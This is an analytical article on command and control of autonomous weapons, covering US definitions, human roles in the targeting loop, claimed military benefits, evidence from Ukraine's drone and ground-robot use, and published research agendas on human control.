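# Command and control of autonomous weapons: methods and open research questions

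## What does command and control mean when a weapon chooses its own targets?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Command and control (C2) is the work of deciding what a force will do and directing it as it acts, along with the people, procedures and equipment this requires. When a commander sends out a weapon that will find its own target, someone has to give it a task, set its limits, learn what it did and answer for the result.

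Navies have faced this problem on a small scale since the 1980s. The scale is now changing. In September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new warfare command for autonomous weapons, including drones, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

### One order, from intent to report

Command is the authority and responsibility to decide what a force will do and with what means. Control is directing and correcting forces so that they carry out those decisions. In *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology*, an opinion column in The Cipher Brief, Joey Gagnard divides command into authority, responsibility and decision-making. Authority is power handed down from above to make decisions and spend resources. Responsibility means answering, legally and ethically, for what the unit does or fails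 to do. Decision-making turns a broad intent into orders that people can act on. The division is useful because a commander can delegate some of these parts but not others. Gagnard claims that a commander can delegate control to a machine and still keep command.

Mission command is a way of commanding people in which the commander states the purpose and limits of a task and leaves the method to the subordinate. The subordinate can then still act sensibly when the plan has failed and radio contact is lost.

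Suppose a brigade commander's intent is to keep enemy tanks from crossing a river before six in the morning and to leave the bridge standing for her own use. Her staff turn this intent into tasks and assign one to a company with loitering munitions, small flying bombs that circle over an area until they find a target. The company's order specifies an area on the far bank, the hours from two to six, tanks as the only permitted target, and a village to avoid. The captain decides to send two munitions over the road and hold one back. An operator enters the settings and launches the two munitions.

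A pilot steering a munition by video link finds a tank, judges that it is a lawful target and flies the munition into it. An autonomous munition does all of this alone. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that last rewrote US policy on these weapons, described the steps to Jordan Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. The munition flies to its area and switches on a seeker, and an image classifier checks one object after another until one matches a target such as a Russian tank. The munition then attacks.

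The last step is to report the result. Someone tells the captain that one tank is burning and two have turned back, and the captain tells brigade. The commander compares the result with what she wanted and moves her remaining munitions. This correction is control in the strict sense, and it depends on the report. A munition that destroys itself in the attack can send pictures only until impact, so another drone or an observer has to confirm the result. If the enemy jams the link, the captain may know only that he launched two munitions and that neither came back.

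Gagnard gives two sample taskings that show how little the wording of an order may reveal about what it delegates to a machine. In the first, a machine conducts surveillance to identify the enemy within a defined area. In the second, set in high-intensity fighting with no civilians present, it is to "identify and destroy targets" in a defined area. The orders differ by a few words, but the second lets the machine choose what to attack.

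### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the usual reference for the term "autonomous weapon system". It defines one as a system that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. The definition includes operator-supervised weapons, which can fire without a person's input even though a person can step in and end the engagement.

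A semi-autonomous weapon system, by contrast, is meant to engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It may track and rank them, time the shot and steer itself to the target. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. If the operator at the river marks three tanks on the road and the munition homes in on those three, it is semi-autonomous, however advanced its guidance. If the operator instead tells it to look for tanks of that model between the road and the water, it is autonomous.

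The first version of the directive, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) described when it appeared in 2012, had "a human operator" where the 2023 text has "an operator". The change is minor because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person. The department has never used the directive to forbid such weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained before the 2023 revision that a military organisation that wants to develop one must either pass a demanding senior review or fall under an exemption. Public debate often misses Horowitz's point that the directive governs how the Pentagon develops and fields these weapons, while other policy and the law of war govern who decides to use force on the battlefield.

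In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The stated aim is to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the "compressed" timetable, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline fell in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. No news of a finished revision had surfaced by early December, so the 2023 definitions appear to be still in force.

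The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun from the 1980s that defends a ship at close range, shows how the definitions work. When more missiles are coming in than the crew can handle, Horowitz explains, an operator switches on an algorithm that targets and hits them automatically. Under the directive, this makes the Phalanx an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The department exempts such weapons from senior review when they defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attack and fire only at objects. The most important human decision comes early, when the operator switches the gun to automatic.

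The second weapon is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on the emissions of an enemy radar. A pilot who believes there is a hostile radar ahead launches the missile. After some distance, it turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises the missile after launch. Horowitz points out that the radar might be on the roof of a school or a hospital.

Horowitz estimates that about 40 armed forces have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) found that most weapons able to find and engage targets alone were defensive, worked under human supervision and were meant to fire by themselves only when people could not react in time. Loitering weapons were the only offensive type they knew of. The war in Ukraine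 has since made offensive use a more pressing issue. Horowitz says some Ukrainian attack drones can now complete their attack when jamming cuts the link to the pilot in the last kilometre. Whether such a drone is autonomous under the directive depends on whether the pilot had already picked the target when the link failed.

### The dispute over definitions

Experts disagree even about the anti-radiation missile. Horowitz calls it semi-autonomous, while Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, apply the same American definition and count it as autonomous. The directive allows both readings because it treats a missile that locks on after launch as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that the seeker will find only the target they selected. A pilot who fires at a radar whose position he knows meets that test, but one who fires into a valley where radars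 may or may not switch on probably does not. The missile is identical in both cases, so its classification depends partly on how people use it.

Lundgren and Wood call the American definition the "standard" view, which the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch broadly share. They object that it covers too many weapons, including landmines, which the Pentagon exempts from the directive through a separate exclusion. They contrast it with a "demanding" view that counts far fewer weapons as autonomous. British doctrine of 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which let the UK declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. The UK has since softened the wording. In 2026 a United Nations expert group in Geneva agreed on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons that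 is close to the American one but adds the condition that the weapon can engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood think this is still too broad, because a weapon built to hit only objects can kill people with falling debris. They propose a basic definition to which users add terms for the specific system.

The dispute over definitions reached the newspapers in 2026, when the AI company Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Horowitz objected to the company's phrase "fully autonomous weapons", "because nobody knows what they mean", but not to its position that large language models are unsuited to such weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also sees the lack of an agreed meaning as a critical gap, and argues for updating the existing definitions. Whatever its faults, the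 American definition has a practical advantage for questions of command because it depends on who picks the target, which is the decision a commander gives up.

### In, on and out of the loop

Public discussion mostly uses different terms, based on a person's role in the "loop" of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing. A person is in the loop if the weapon cannot fire until that person approves. A person is on the loop if the weapon fires by itself while the person watches and can stop it. A person is out of the loop if nobody can intervene once the weapon is activated.

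The labels show whether a person has a place in the cycle, but not how much time he has, what he can see or what he is allowed to do. The Phalanx operator is on the loop, but a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers three kilometres in ten seconds, and in that time he would have to notice a mistake, understand it and stop the gun. Two drone operators may both be in the loop when one has watched a truck for twenty minutes and the other gets a two-second look at a box on a screen marked "tank". The pilot who fires an anti-radiation missile is out of the loop after launch, yet may have spent the morning studying the radar it was meant to hit. Authority varies just as much, since a sergeant can have a stop button but also standing orders to call the captain before he touches it.

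Writers use the labels to mean different things. Gagnard praises autonomy for achieving effects without a human in the loop, "where they are most vulnerable", by which he seems to mean people within reach of enemy fire. CSIS noted that "human in the loop" never appeared in US defence policy, and the Pentagon's 2023 definitions do not use it either.

### Weapons and decision support

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets, plans or priorities to a person who decides, and it does not fire weapons itself. At the river it might be a program at brigade headquarters that goes through drone video, marks eleven probable tanks on a map and suggests which to hit first. An officer accepts or rejects the list, and a gun crew or a pilot carries out any strikes.

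The Pentagon is building many AI weapons and tools. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a review of ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets, process surveillance and help with tactical decisions. KJZZ reports that six of the ten officials surveyed said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems continuously after deployment. The sample is small, and some of the projects are at an early stage. The figures also combine weapons and tools, so they don't show which has the worse problem.

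The legal difference between the two kinds is sometimes slight. The department's directive applies only to weapon systems, but the functions it lists for semi-autonomous weapons include cuing potential targets to operators and ranking the targets operators have selected. Software that does this in a missile launcher falls under the directive, while nearly the same software on a headquarters server presumably does not.

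In use, the difference can shrink further through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An officer who approves every proposal within seconds formally has the final say, but the software has in effect picked the targets. Schneider, introducing his interview with Horowitz, sees the real risks less in killer drones than in "generals over-trusting their dashboards". When Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would prevent friendly fire, he listed autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and targeting recommendations separately. This distinction is sensible because the remedies differ. A commander can slow down an officer who approves too quickly, or give him better information. With an autonomous weapon, most of the checking has to happen before launch.

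### A subordinate that cannot ask

Suppose a lieutenant with an anti-tank team is ordered to stop enemy tanks at a river, and finds them standing among ambulances, with their crews outside and their hands up. His order doesn't cover this, but he knows why the brigade wanted the tanks stopped, so he holds his fire and calls the captain to ask whether the order still stands. A loitering munition sent to do the same job has only a classifier, an area and a time limit. It detects tanks inside the area before the time limit expires, so it attacks, and the attack is within its instructions.

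Engineers can build in a partial substitute for the lieutenant's question. The Pentagon requires a weapon to break off an engagement or get further input from the operator if it cannot complete the engagement within the limits its commander and operator intended. This works for conditions that somebody foresaw and the sensors can measure, such as an expired time limit. Getting input also requires a working link, and jamming is one of the main reasons armed forces want autonomy. Before launch, a commander therefore has to write into the task much of what a trained subordinate would have supplied unprompted. Thirty munitions with the same software are also likely to misread a confusing scene in the same way, whereas thirty lieutenants would interpret it in various ways. Whether mission command can work at all with such weapons is disputed.

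Autonomous weapons change responsibility less in law than in practice. Horowitz holds that US law and treaty obligations require human responsibility and accountability for the use of force, whether the weapon is a bow and arrow or an autonomous missile. The directive therefore places its duties of care on the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon. Gagnard leaves all responsibility for the mission with the commander. But a human subordinate also answers for his own conduct, since he can refuse an unlawful order and a court can try him for a crime. A court cannot try a munition, so the share of responsibility a subordinate would have carried falls to the people involved with the weapon, each of whom may have seen only a part of the process. For example, an engineer chose the training images, an official approved the design, a captain drew the area on the map and an operator launched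 the weapon.

Horowitz is fairly confident that armed forces will handle this well, because commanders whose lives depend on their weapons have every reason to reject unreliable ones. This argument is persuasive for a weapon that breaks down or attacks its own side, but less so for one that works as designed and strikes the wrong people far from friendly forces, since that doesn't put the commanders' lives at risk.

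## What military benefits are claimed, and what does each demand of command?

Armed forces accept weapons that cannot ask for clarification because they hope to act faster, field more weapons, keep fighting when radio links fail, need fewer people, lose fewer of them and strike more precisely. Kuptel and Williams (2014) listed most of these benefits in *Autonomy in Defence Systems*, policy guidance from a multinational project led by NATO's transformation command. They warned that each benefit comes with trade-offs, which analysts can judge only for a particular system doing a particular task. Each claimed benefit also depends on something a commander has to decide or supply.

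### Six claims

Kuptel and Williams sum up the case for speed as "He who decides fastest, wins!" Software processes sensor data far faster than people can, which should shorten the time between seeing a target and hitting it. At the river, a drone films a tank, a program marks it, an officer approves the attack and a munition flies to the target. If filming and marking take ten seconds but the officer has twenty other proposals and needs five minutes, a program twice as fast saves five seconds at most. Speed therefore depends on decision rights, the rules on which person or machine may make which decision. The commander has to settle beforehand which attacks may go ahead without approval, and find enough officers to approve the rest in time. Tollast's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a paper for the London defence institute RUSI, examines the difficulties that arise when armies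 speed up and automate these decisions.

The case for using more drones starts with their low price. An attack drone can cost as little as $400, according to an opinion piece on Ukraine in The Cipher Brief, and Ukraine set aside $2.8 billion for such drones in 2025, enough for seven million at that price. But a remotely piloted drone needs a pilot for its whole flight, so the supply of pilots limits how many can fly at once. Autonomy raises that limit if one person can direct several drones, which researchers have studied in experiments. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's ambassador to the UK, predicts in the same piece that robots will soon fight in large AI-powered swarms. But thirty munitions with identical instructions may all dive at the first tank on the road and leave the others untouched, unless the commander splits the area between them or they can coordinate over their own link.

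Experts interviewed for *Without GPS and constant communication*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, expect autonomy to keep drones useful under jamming. The operator guides the drone towards the target area, and software takes over when the link fails. The order therefore has to be complete before launch, including when to abort, because the operator can't update the drone if, for example, friendly troops cross a river after the link has failed. Kuptel and Williams add that a drone that needs fewer commands may need more data of other kinds, for instance from sensors elsewhere, so it can still depend on radio.

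The boldest claim about personnel comes from Brigadier General Andrii Biletskyi, who told Reuters that his Third Army Corps wants to replace about a third of its frontline troops with ground robots by the end of 2026 (*Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*). A robot with a machine gun takes over a post that soldiers held, and in time one supervisor replaces several drivers. Kuptel and Williams also expected swarm managers to need less training than pilots. For all of this, a commander has to provide supervisors and people to prepare and repair the machines.

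Fewer casualties is a separate claim, since an army can move people out of danger without needing fewer of them. Ukraine's defence ministry says ground robots minimise the risk to people at the front, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Remote control is enough to send a machine under fire while its operator stays back, though autonomy may let the operator sit further away. The commander has to protect the operators, who become targets themselves, and decide how to use the added safety. Biletskyi expects commanders to try daring operations that would once have lost too many lives. Kuptel and Williams feared that states, too, might use force more readily, and that an enemy who gains little by destroying robots might attack civilians instead.

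Kuptel and Williams thought machines might also tell civilians from combatants more accurately than soldiers do, and without anger or fear, though they called this only a possibility. "Precision" here means both hitting the chosen object and choosing the right one. Guidance software can make a munition more likely to hit the object, but choosing the right one depends on how well the order describes the target and how recent the commander's information is about who else is nearby.

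| Claimed benefit | Who claims it | What autonomy is to do | What command must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster action | Kuptel and Williams | Process sensor data and propose or start attacks at machine speed | Rules on which attacks need no approval, and enough people to approve the rest |
| Greater numbers | Zaluzhnyi, in The Cipher Brief | Free each drone from its own pilot | A division of areas and targets, and a workable load for each operator |
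| Operation without a radio link | Experts in UNN | Navigate and aim after jamming cuts the link | A complete order before launch, with conditions for giving up |
| Fewer personnel | Biletskyi, in Reuters | Hold posts and drive routes with less human labour | Supervisors, planners and mechanics |
| Fewer own casualties | Ukraine's defence ministry, in Kyiv Independent | Take the exposed place and let operators move back | Protection for operators, and a decision on how much risk to take with machines |
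| More precise force | Kuptel and Williams | Recognise targets and correct the final approach | A sound target description and current information on civilians and friendly troops |

### Bovet Emanuel's targeting experiments

Peter Bovet Emanuel, a lieutenant colonel in the Swedish Armed Forces, tested the claims about speed and precision in the laboratory. His doctoral thesis, *Exploring decision advantages*, defended in May 2025, covers joint targeting, NATO's process for choosing and ranking targets and matching each with a suitable means of attack. The Swedish Defence University's *Remedies within warfare practices* describes the research design. He defined two situations in which human limits of comprehension and speed hamper targeting staffs, built an AI model for each, and ran experiments that allow comparison with current practice.

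Bovet Emanuel and a colleague at the defence company Saab trained a neural network on satellite images to predict how terrain affects the spread of radio signals. The network recommends the best sites for a radar protecting a given object. A staff looking for enemy radars can use the same recommendations to decide where to point its sensors. After training on 500 to 1,000 images, the network took seven minutes to produce a result, compared with nine hours for more traditional models, according to the Swedish Defence University's *Innovative AI research about military decision support* (2023).

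The other model uses optimisation, which searches for the best solution under many conditions, and runs on IBM software. It assigns weapons to targets of different priority when there are too few weapons for all of them, and officers can adjust it to their commander's priorities. Bovet Emanuel accepts that skilled staffs make these assignments well even when the situation keeps changing, but he expects them to struggle when many valuable targets appear within a short time.

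Bovet Emanuel concludes that AI can make targeting faster, more precise and more efficient, and that decision-making will become a collaboration between people and machines, according to the Swedish Defence University's *How AI can improve military decision support*. The figures support a narrower claim, because the gain of about 77 times, from nine hours to seven minutes, compares one computer method with another on a single calculation. It doesn't show how much sooner a staff with the model would strike a radar, or how often the radar would be where the model predicts. Both models are also decision-support systems, so the thesis offers little direct evidence about weapons that choose their own targets. Bovet Emanuel calls for research on how such support affects command authority. He has since taken part in a trial in which Swedish and Norwegian officers and researchers used an AI tool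 in a planning exercise. *Comprehensive Shield 2025* (Bovet-Emanuel, Rise and colleagues, 2026) presents the trial as an exploratory study.

### What remote control achieved in Ukraine

Ukraine has tested these claims under harder conditions, because it is short of soldiers and its drone operators are dying. One brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week to attacks by Rubicon, Russia's elite drone unit, according to The Cipher Brief. Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister, disclosed on taking office that 200,000 troops were absent without leave and that two million men were evading mobilisation. According to the same article, frontline units are at 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength, and some are at 30 per cent. In February 2026, *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) described a front line increasingly held by machines.

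Operators drove most of these machines by remote control. In late 2025 armed ground robots held frontline positions for 45 days, which Ukrainian officials called a first in modern warfare. People steered them from safe locations, and the robots needed reloading every 48 hours, about 22 times in all. When Reuters visited NC13, the corps' ground-robot unit, in 2026, operators in a command centre used handheld controllers to fire a machine gun into a line of trees. The unit's deputy commander, a former infantryman with the call sign "Bar", believes many of his friends would still be alive if the army had used such robots widely earlier in the war. He also says that robots struggle with obstacles and cannot clear a building or a trench as infantry can.

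Attacking with robots alone has proved harder than holding a position with them. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes an assault that Russian drones defeated, though Axe thinks the next 28 robots might get through.

Most of the robots' work is carrying supplies. Ukraine's defence ministry counted 31,398 ground-robot missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January. The total comes from units' logs of successful missions, which earn them points to buy equipment, so units have a reason to report every success and the count leaves out failures. It also doesn't measure lives saved. The Artan special operations unit evacuated 45 troops and delivered more than 41 tonnes of supplies by robot in the summer of 2026, according to Ukrainian military intelligence figures in London Business News' *The machines taking the bullets* (2026). Artan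 did not disclose how many robots it used or lost. Across the whole army, robots carry out no more than 0.3 per cent of medical evacuations, according to UA.NEWS's *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026).

Nordic Defence Sector reports that the Swedish Defence Research Agency found even technically limited systems highly effective in Ukraine when soldiers adapted their methods and tactics to them. These results support the claim about casualties, since each supply run by robot can spare a driver the trip. They are weak evidence for autonomous weapons, because a person was driving or aiming the systems.

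### What autonomy has added

Autonomy has contributed less, and more recently. According to The Cipher Brief, most Ukrainian systems keep an operator in or on the loop and use autonomy to fly the last stretch, navigate through jamming or avoid collisions.

The best-documented case is terminal guidance, software that steers a drone into its target at the end of the flight. Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* reports that in September 2026 the defence ministry and Brave1, a state-backed defence technology cluster, tested seven companies' products. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it after the pilot had let go of the controls. Six of the seven companies passed, which required at least two hits in three attempts.

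Testing every maker's drone in the same scenario was an advance, but three attempts give little evidence of reliability. A drone that hits half the time would pass such a test half the time. The published rules also don't mention jamming, decoys or friendly vehicles. And if the pilot chose the vehicle before the software locked on, the test measured the drone's ability to hit a target but not to choose one.

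The ministry also says that hits with AI guidance have risen tenfold since the start of the year. It published no totals with this figure, so the increase might be from 50 hits to 500 or from 5,000 to 50,000. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* cites the same two bodies as its source, and an independent count would help. The rise does suggest that units in combat find the guidance useful, since they decide when to switch it on.

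Autonomy goes further in air defence. With some interceptors, the operator locks onto an incoming drone and the interceptor completes the attack by itself, which helps it cope with bad weather, jamming and human error, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026). Like the Phalanx, the Octopus interceptor needs no human approval for each engagement.

Ground vehicles have barely begun to operate autonomously. In October 2026 a regiment of the Khartiia corps ran its first autonomous supply mission, in which a vehicle travelled 19 km in the Kharkiv sector (Militarnyi, *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission*, 2026). The vehicle was semi-autonomous, meaning one that moves, searches or aims by itself but needs a person's order for some functions. Before it left, soldiers scanned the route with a laser and built a three-dimensional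 model of it. This one trip shows that the method can work on a route soldiers have already scanned, but not how often it will work or whether it will work where nobody can go ahead with a scanner.

### Does autonomy save personnel?

Biletskyi argues that automation will free people for planning and decisions. On the Khartiia run, the operators had less driving to do, but they spent the time watching for mines and ambushes by enemy drones, according to UA.NEWS. The regiment also had to scan the route beforehand. Some of the drivers' work had moved to planning and supervision.

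Kuptel and Williams saw this pattern in 2014, when they wrote that many recent deployments of unmanned systems had created "unforeseen manning requirements" because people had to process the data and to oversee and maintain the machines. They also thought it wrong to see the interest in autonomy as mainly a drive to cut staff or costs, and found too little rigorous analysis to claim that it saves money. Their evidence predates today's software, which does much of the sorting that analysts once did, but better software can also create work. Avengers, a Ukrainian AI platform that searches drone and camera feeds, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief. That is more than one a minute around the clock, and people still validate the targets. If they don't have time to do it properly, the saving in staff weakens human control.

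Maintenance is the other large demand. Reuters found that workshops for ground robots have sprung up along the whole 1,200-kilometre front. In *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"* (Mukhina, 2026), a unit commander says that robots near Kupiansk once completed 12 to 15 missions but now last three or four, because of attack drones and mines. A hundred missions used to take seven or eight robots and now take 25 to 33, and somebody has to build, deliver and prepare each one.

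Autonomy can save fewer staff than the cut in drivers suggests, as an invented example shows. A company runs ten supply robots by remote control with ten drivers, four mechanics and two planners, 16 people in all. Autonomy then lets one person watch five robots, so two supervisors replace the ten drivers. But the company also needs two more people to scan routes and one to look after the navigation software, which brings its staff to 11. The number of people operating the robots has fallen by 80 per cent, but total staff has fallen by only 31 per cent. If the robots wear out faster, the company may need more mechanics too. Bovet Emanuel thinks armed forces may also need AI advisers at headquarters who understand how the software goes wrong, much as they have legal advisers now.

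The evidence is clearer that robots reduce the number of people in the most dangerous places than that they reduce the number an army needs. That may be reason enough for Ukraine to use them. A mechanic in a workshop is much more likely to survive the month than a driver on a supply route, and the mechanic's job can go to someone who couldn't serve in the infantry. But a general who plans to replace a third of his frontline troops with robots should count the people needed to support each robot before giving up those soldiers.

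### The cost of failure and the cost of waiting

All six benefits depend on the machines working where the commander sends them. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, doubt that armed forces can rely on this. AI systems are often brittle, meaning that their performance can fall quickly when conditions differ from their training data, even in ways a person would consider irrelevant. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe. As engineers adjust it to pass those tests, it can get worse in the tropics without anyone noticing. The researchers also expect commanders to trust faulty advice too readily. When such weapons fail, their speed and numbers become disadvantages, because they make more mistakes before anyone can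 react.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also worry about escalation. An autonomous patrol on a tense border might mistake warning shots for an attack and return fire, or recommend doing so. Uncertainty about what such weapons can do already encourages rivals to invest in them, for fear of falling behind. The researchers are arguing for regulation, and their border case is hypothetical. However, brittleness is well documented in civilian AI, and people close to the war in Ukraine share the concern. An expert interviewed by UNN warned that an error during a 200-kilometre flight without an operator could make a drone a threat to friendly troops or civilians.

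The Cipher Brief replies most directly that waiting for a person to act also kills people. Suppose 60 attack drones reach a city within five minutes and an operator needs ten seconds to approve each interception. He can approve only 30, so the other 30 get through. Delay also kills soldiers on the ground. Evacuating a wounded Ukrainian soldier now takes 24 to 72 hours, and the article describes a man who lost a leg to a shrapnel wound that should have been easy to treat. An army that holds back a useful robot until it is nearly perfect leaves more wounded soldiers waiting.

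This reply is convincing for interceptors because their targets are uncrewed, the area is known and a person is too slow, although failing to recognise a friendly aircraft in the same sky would be a serious danger. It is less convincing for a munition that searches for vehicles near a village, where a mistake may kill civilians and waiting an extra minute often does little harm. It also applies to only some of the machines in Ukraine, since a remote-controlled supply robot can save a driver without choosing any targets. Escalation matters most before a war or at its edges, whereas Russia and Ukraine have been exchanging fire for years. The Cipher Brief article similarly proposes keeping human approval for slow, high-stakes decisions and allowing supervised autonomy in fast, high-volume defence.

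## What research do practitioners and analysts say is missing?

To benefit from autonomous weapons, a commander has to supply approval rules, supervisors, complete orders and sound target descriptions, but there is little evidence on how to do this well. Since 2015, several groups have listed what armed forces still need to learn or build before they rely on these weapons. Some groups reviewed documents, while others questioned officers and specialists. Their lists record the concerns of informed people and don't measure effects, so a need that appears on every list may matter little in the field.

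### Who drew up the lists

*Issues Regarding the Future Application of Autonomous Systems to Command and Control* (Pilling, 2015) is a literature review written for the Australian defence department's science organisation. It covers stock-market trading software, cars and aircraft as well as weapons. Pilling concludes that human-computer interaction and the law of war may hold back automation more than technical problems do.

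A NATO list of about the same age closes Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*, a collection of essays that grew out of the multinational project for which Kuptel and Williams wrote their policy guidance. The list is a four-page research agenda by the Belgian Major-General Husniaux, then NATO's chief scientist. He drew partly on a 2014 NATO symposium but signed the agenda alone.

The longest list is in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study by the American research centre CNA, formerly the Center for Naval Analyses, and paid for by the US Office of Naval Research. The researchers went through hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, extracted 565 "risk elements" and grouped them into 13 dimensions. Each risk element is a question to ask before handing a decision to a machine. An official buying a weapon can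 turn a question into a contract requirement. To take an invented example, "Can the operator switch the munition off after launch?" becomes "The munition shall let the operator switch it off after launch", which a tester can check. A commander can also use the questions as a checklist before an operation.

The number of questions under each dimension reflects how much people had written about it. Questions about recognising civilians and other protected persons fill about seven pages of the appendix, while those about a mission's duration and area fill about one. The list also draws little on experience with new weapons. In December 2021 Stumborg and colleagues noted that nobody had yet put forward a weapon that required the Pentagon's senior review.

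*Military AI and autonomous weapon systems* (Pekarev, 2024), a University of Tartu dissertation, draws on interviews that Estonian researchers held with 18 likely users: 14 officers, ranging from second lieutenant to lieutenant general, two non-commissioned officers and two civil servants. The interviews took place between July and September 2021 as part of iMUGS, a European Commission project to develop unmanned ground vehicles. Each lasted about an hour and covered 21 main questions that the interviewees had not seen beforehand. Eight interviewees had some familiarity with ground robots from operator training or from serving in a unit that used them. The other ten lacked a thorough understanding of robotics and AI.

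The interviewers deliberately left "AI" and "autonomy" undefined and encouraged people to treat the words as synonyms. This avoided steering the answers, but it can leave unclear whether an officer means a supply vehicle that drives itself or a weapon that picks its own targets. The timing also matters because, as Pekarev points out, all the interviews predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the officers answered four years before armed robots held frontline positions there.

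Pekarev's dissertation combines the interviews with two other studies. He reviewed 41 academic articles from 2015 to 2020 and found an average of 6.3 concerns per article. The main ones were leaving life-and-death decisions to a machine and the legal problems that follow. He also analysed six focus groups with 53 Estonian residents, who watched a video of an armed ground vehicle attacking an enemy vehicle after a remote operator had activated it. Pekarev first sorted the officers' answers into categories from the literature review, then added new categories from the transcripts. This order makes it easy to compare officers with scholars, but it also means that the scholars' concerns shaped what the interviewers asked and how Pekarev read the replies.

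The widest consultation is AutoPractices, a University of Southern Denmark project funded by the European Research Council. *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025) presents its interim results as a "map of practices" grouped under eight themes. By July 2025, 47 people had taken part through an online survey, interviews or one of two workshops, including serving and former military personnel, lawyers, engineers, academics and campaigners. All survey questions were open-ended and optional. The final version, *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (AutoPractices Project, 2026), contains 54 sets of practices from 49 participants, arranged by stage of a system's life, from before development to retirement.

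The project defines "human agency" as people's ability to understand and foresee what a system will do, decide on a suitable action in time, and act in a way that affects how the system works. It assumes that armed forces should strengthen this agency and asked participants how, so the answers can't show whether more human intervention leads to better results. The other sponsors had interests too. The US Navy and the Australian defence department both expected to buy autonomous systems, and iMUGS was developing the kind of vehicle that its researchers asked officers about.

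### Decision rights and the pace of decisions

All the lists deal in some way with who may decide what. Pilling distinguishes three arrangements. Under adjustable autonomy, the person decides which tasks to delegate to the machine. Under adaptive autonomy, the machine is in charge and decides which tasks to give the person. Under mixed initiative, they share the allocation, and each can request that the other take over a difficult task. For example, a supervisor watching five supply robots under adjustable autonomy takes control of one when she thinks the road looks bad. Under adaptive autonomy, the software gives her control of a robot when it can't identify an obstacle, and it may do so while she is busy freeing another robot from a ditch. Pilling lists the transfer of authority and responsibility between people and machines, in both directions, as an issue for defence to work on.

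Husniaux was more concerned with relations between headquarters. In his agenda for Williams and Scharre, he expects autonomy to allow highly decentralised command centres and networks in which machines communicate without direct operator control. He thinks this could blur the boundaries between command levels. If one company's munition finds tanks and passes their position to a neighbouring company's munition, which then attacks, it is unclear which captain made the decision, or whether it was the brigade's. Husniaux asked for research on operational command and battlefield management. Swedish researchers have since used wargames to study the level of command.

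CNA's dimension called "command and control" has two parts. The first is that all practicable measures should be taken to prevent people from losing control of the system. The second is that the system itself should detect and prevent unintended consequences, and shut down systems that may behave in unintended ways. The second part is much harder to build. A munition can detect that it has left its area by comparing its position with a line on a map. But if its classifier confidently mistakes a bus for a tank, the munition has no sign of the error. Catching it would require an independent source of information, such as another sensor or a person.

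The "necessity of autonomy" dimension bears most directly on military benefit. Stumborg and colleagues say that using an autonomous system should bring an advantage in proportion to the risk it adds, and they count a lower chance of harming civilians as an advantage. At the river, a pilot with a clear video link could fly the munition into the tank herself, so letting the munition choose would add risk for little gain. If the enemy jams the link, the pilot can't attack, and autonomy may be worth the risk. To compare the two properly, a commander needs to know how often each kind of munition hits the right target in similar conditions. The results from Ukraine don't yet include such figures.

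The AutoPractices Project treats operational command and tactical employment together because the practices for the two stages overlap. It recommends six sets of practices:

- Use the system only in the circumstances its planners anticipated, as far as possible.
- Follow safeguards that show users when it is not working as planned, including real-time assessment on the battlefield.
- Match human intervention to the risk. Users might slow the system down, override it, switch it off or have several operators review a targeting decision.
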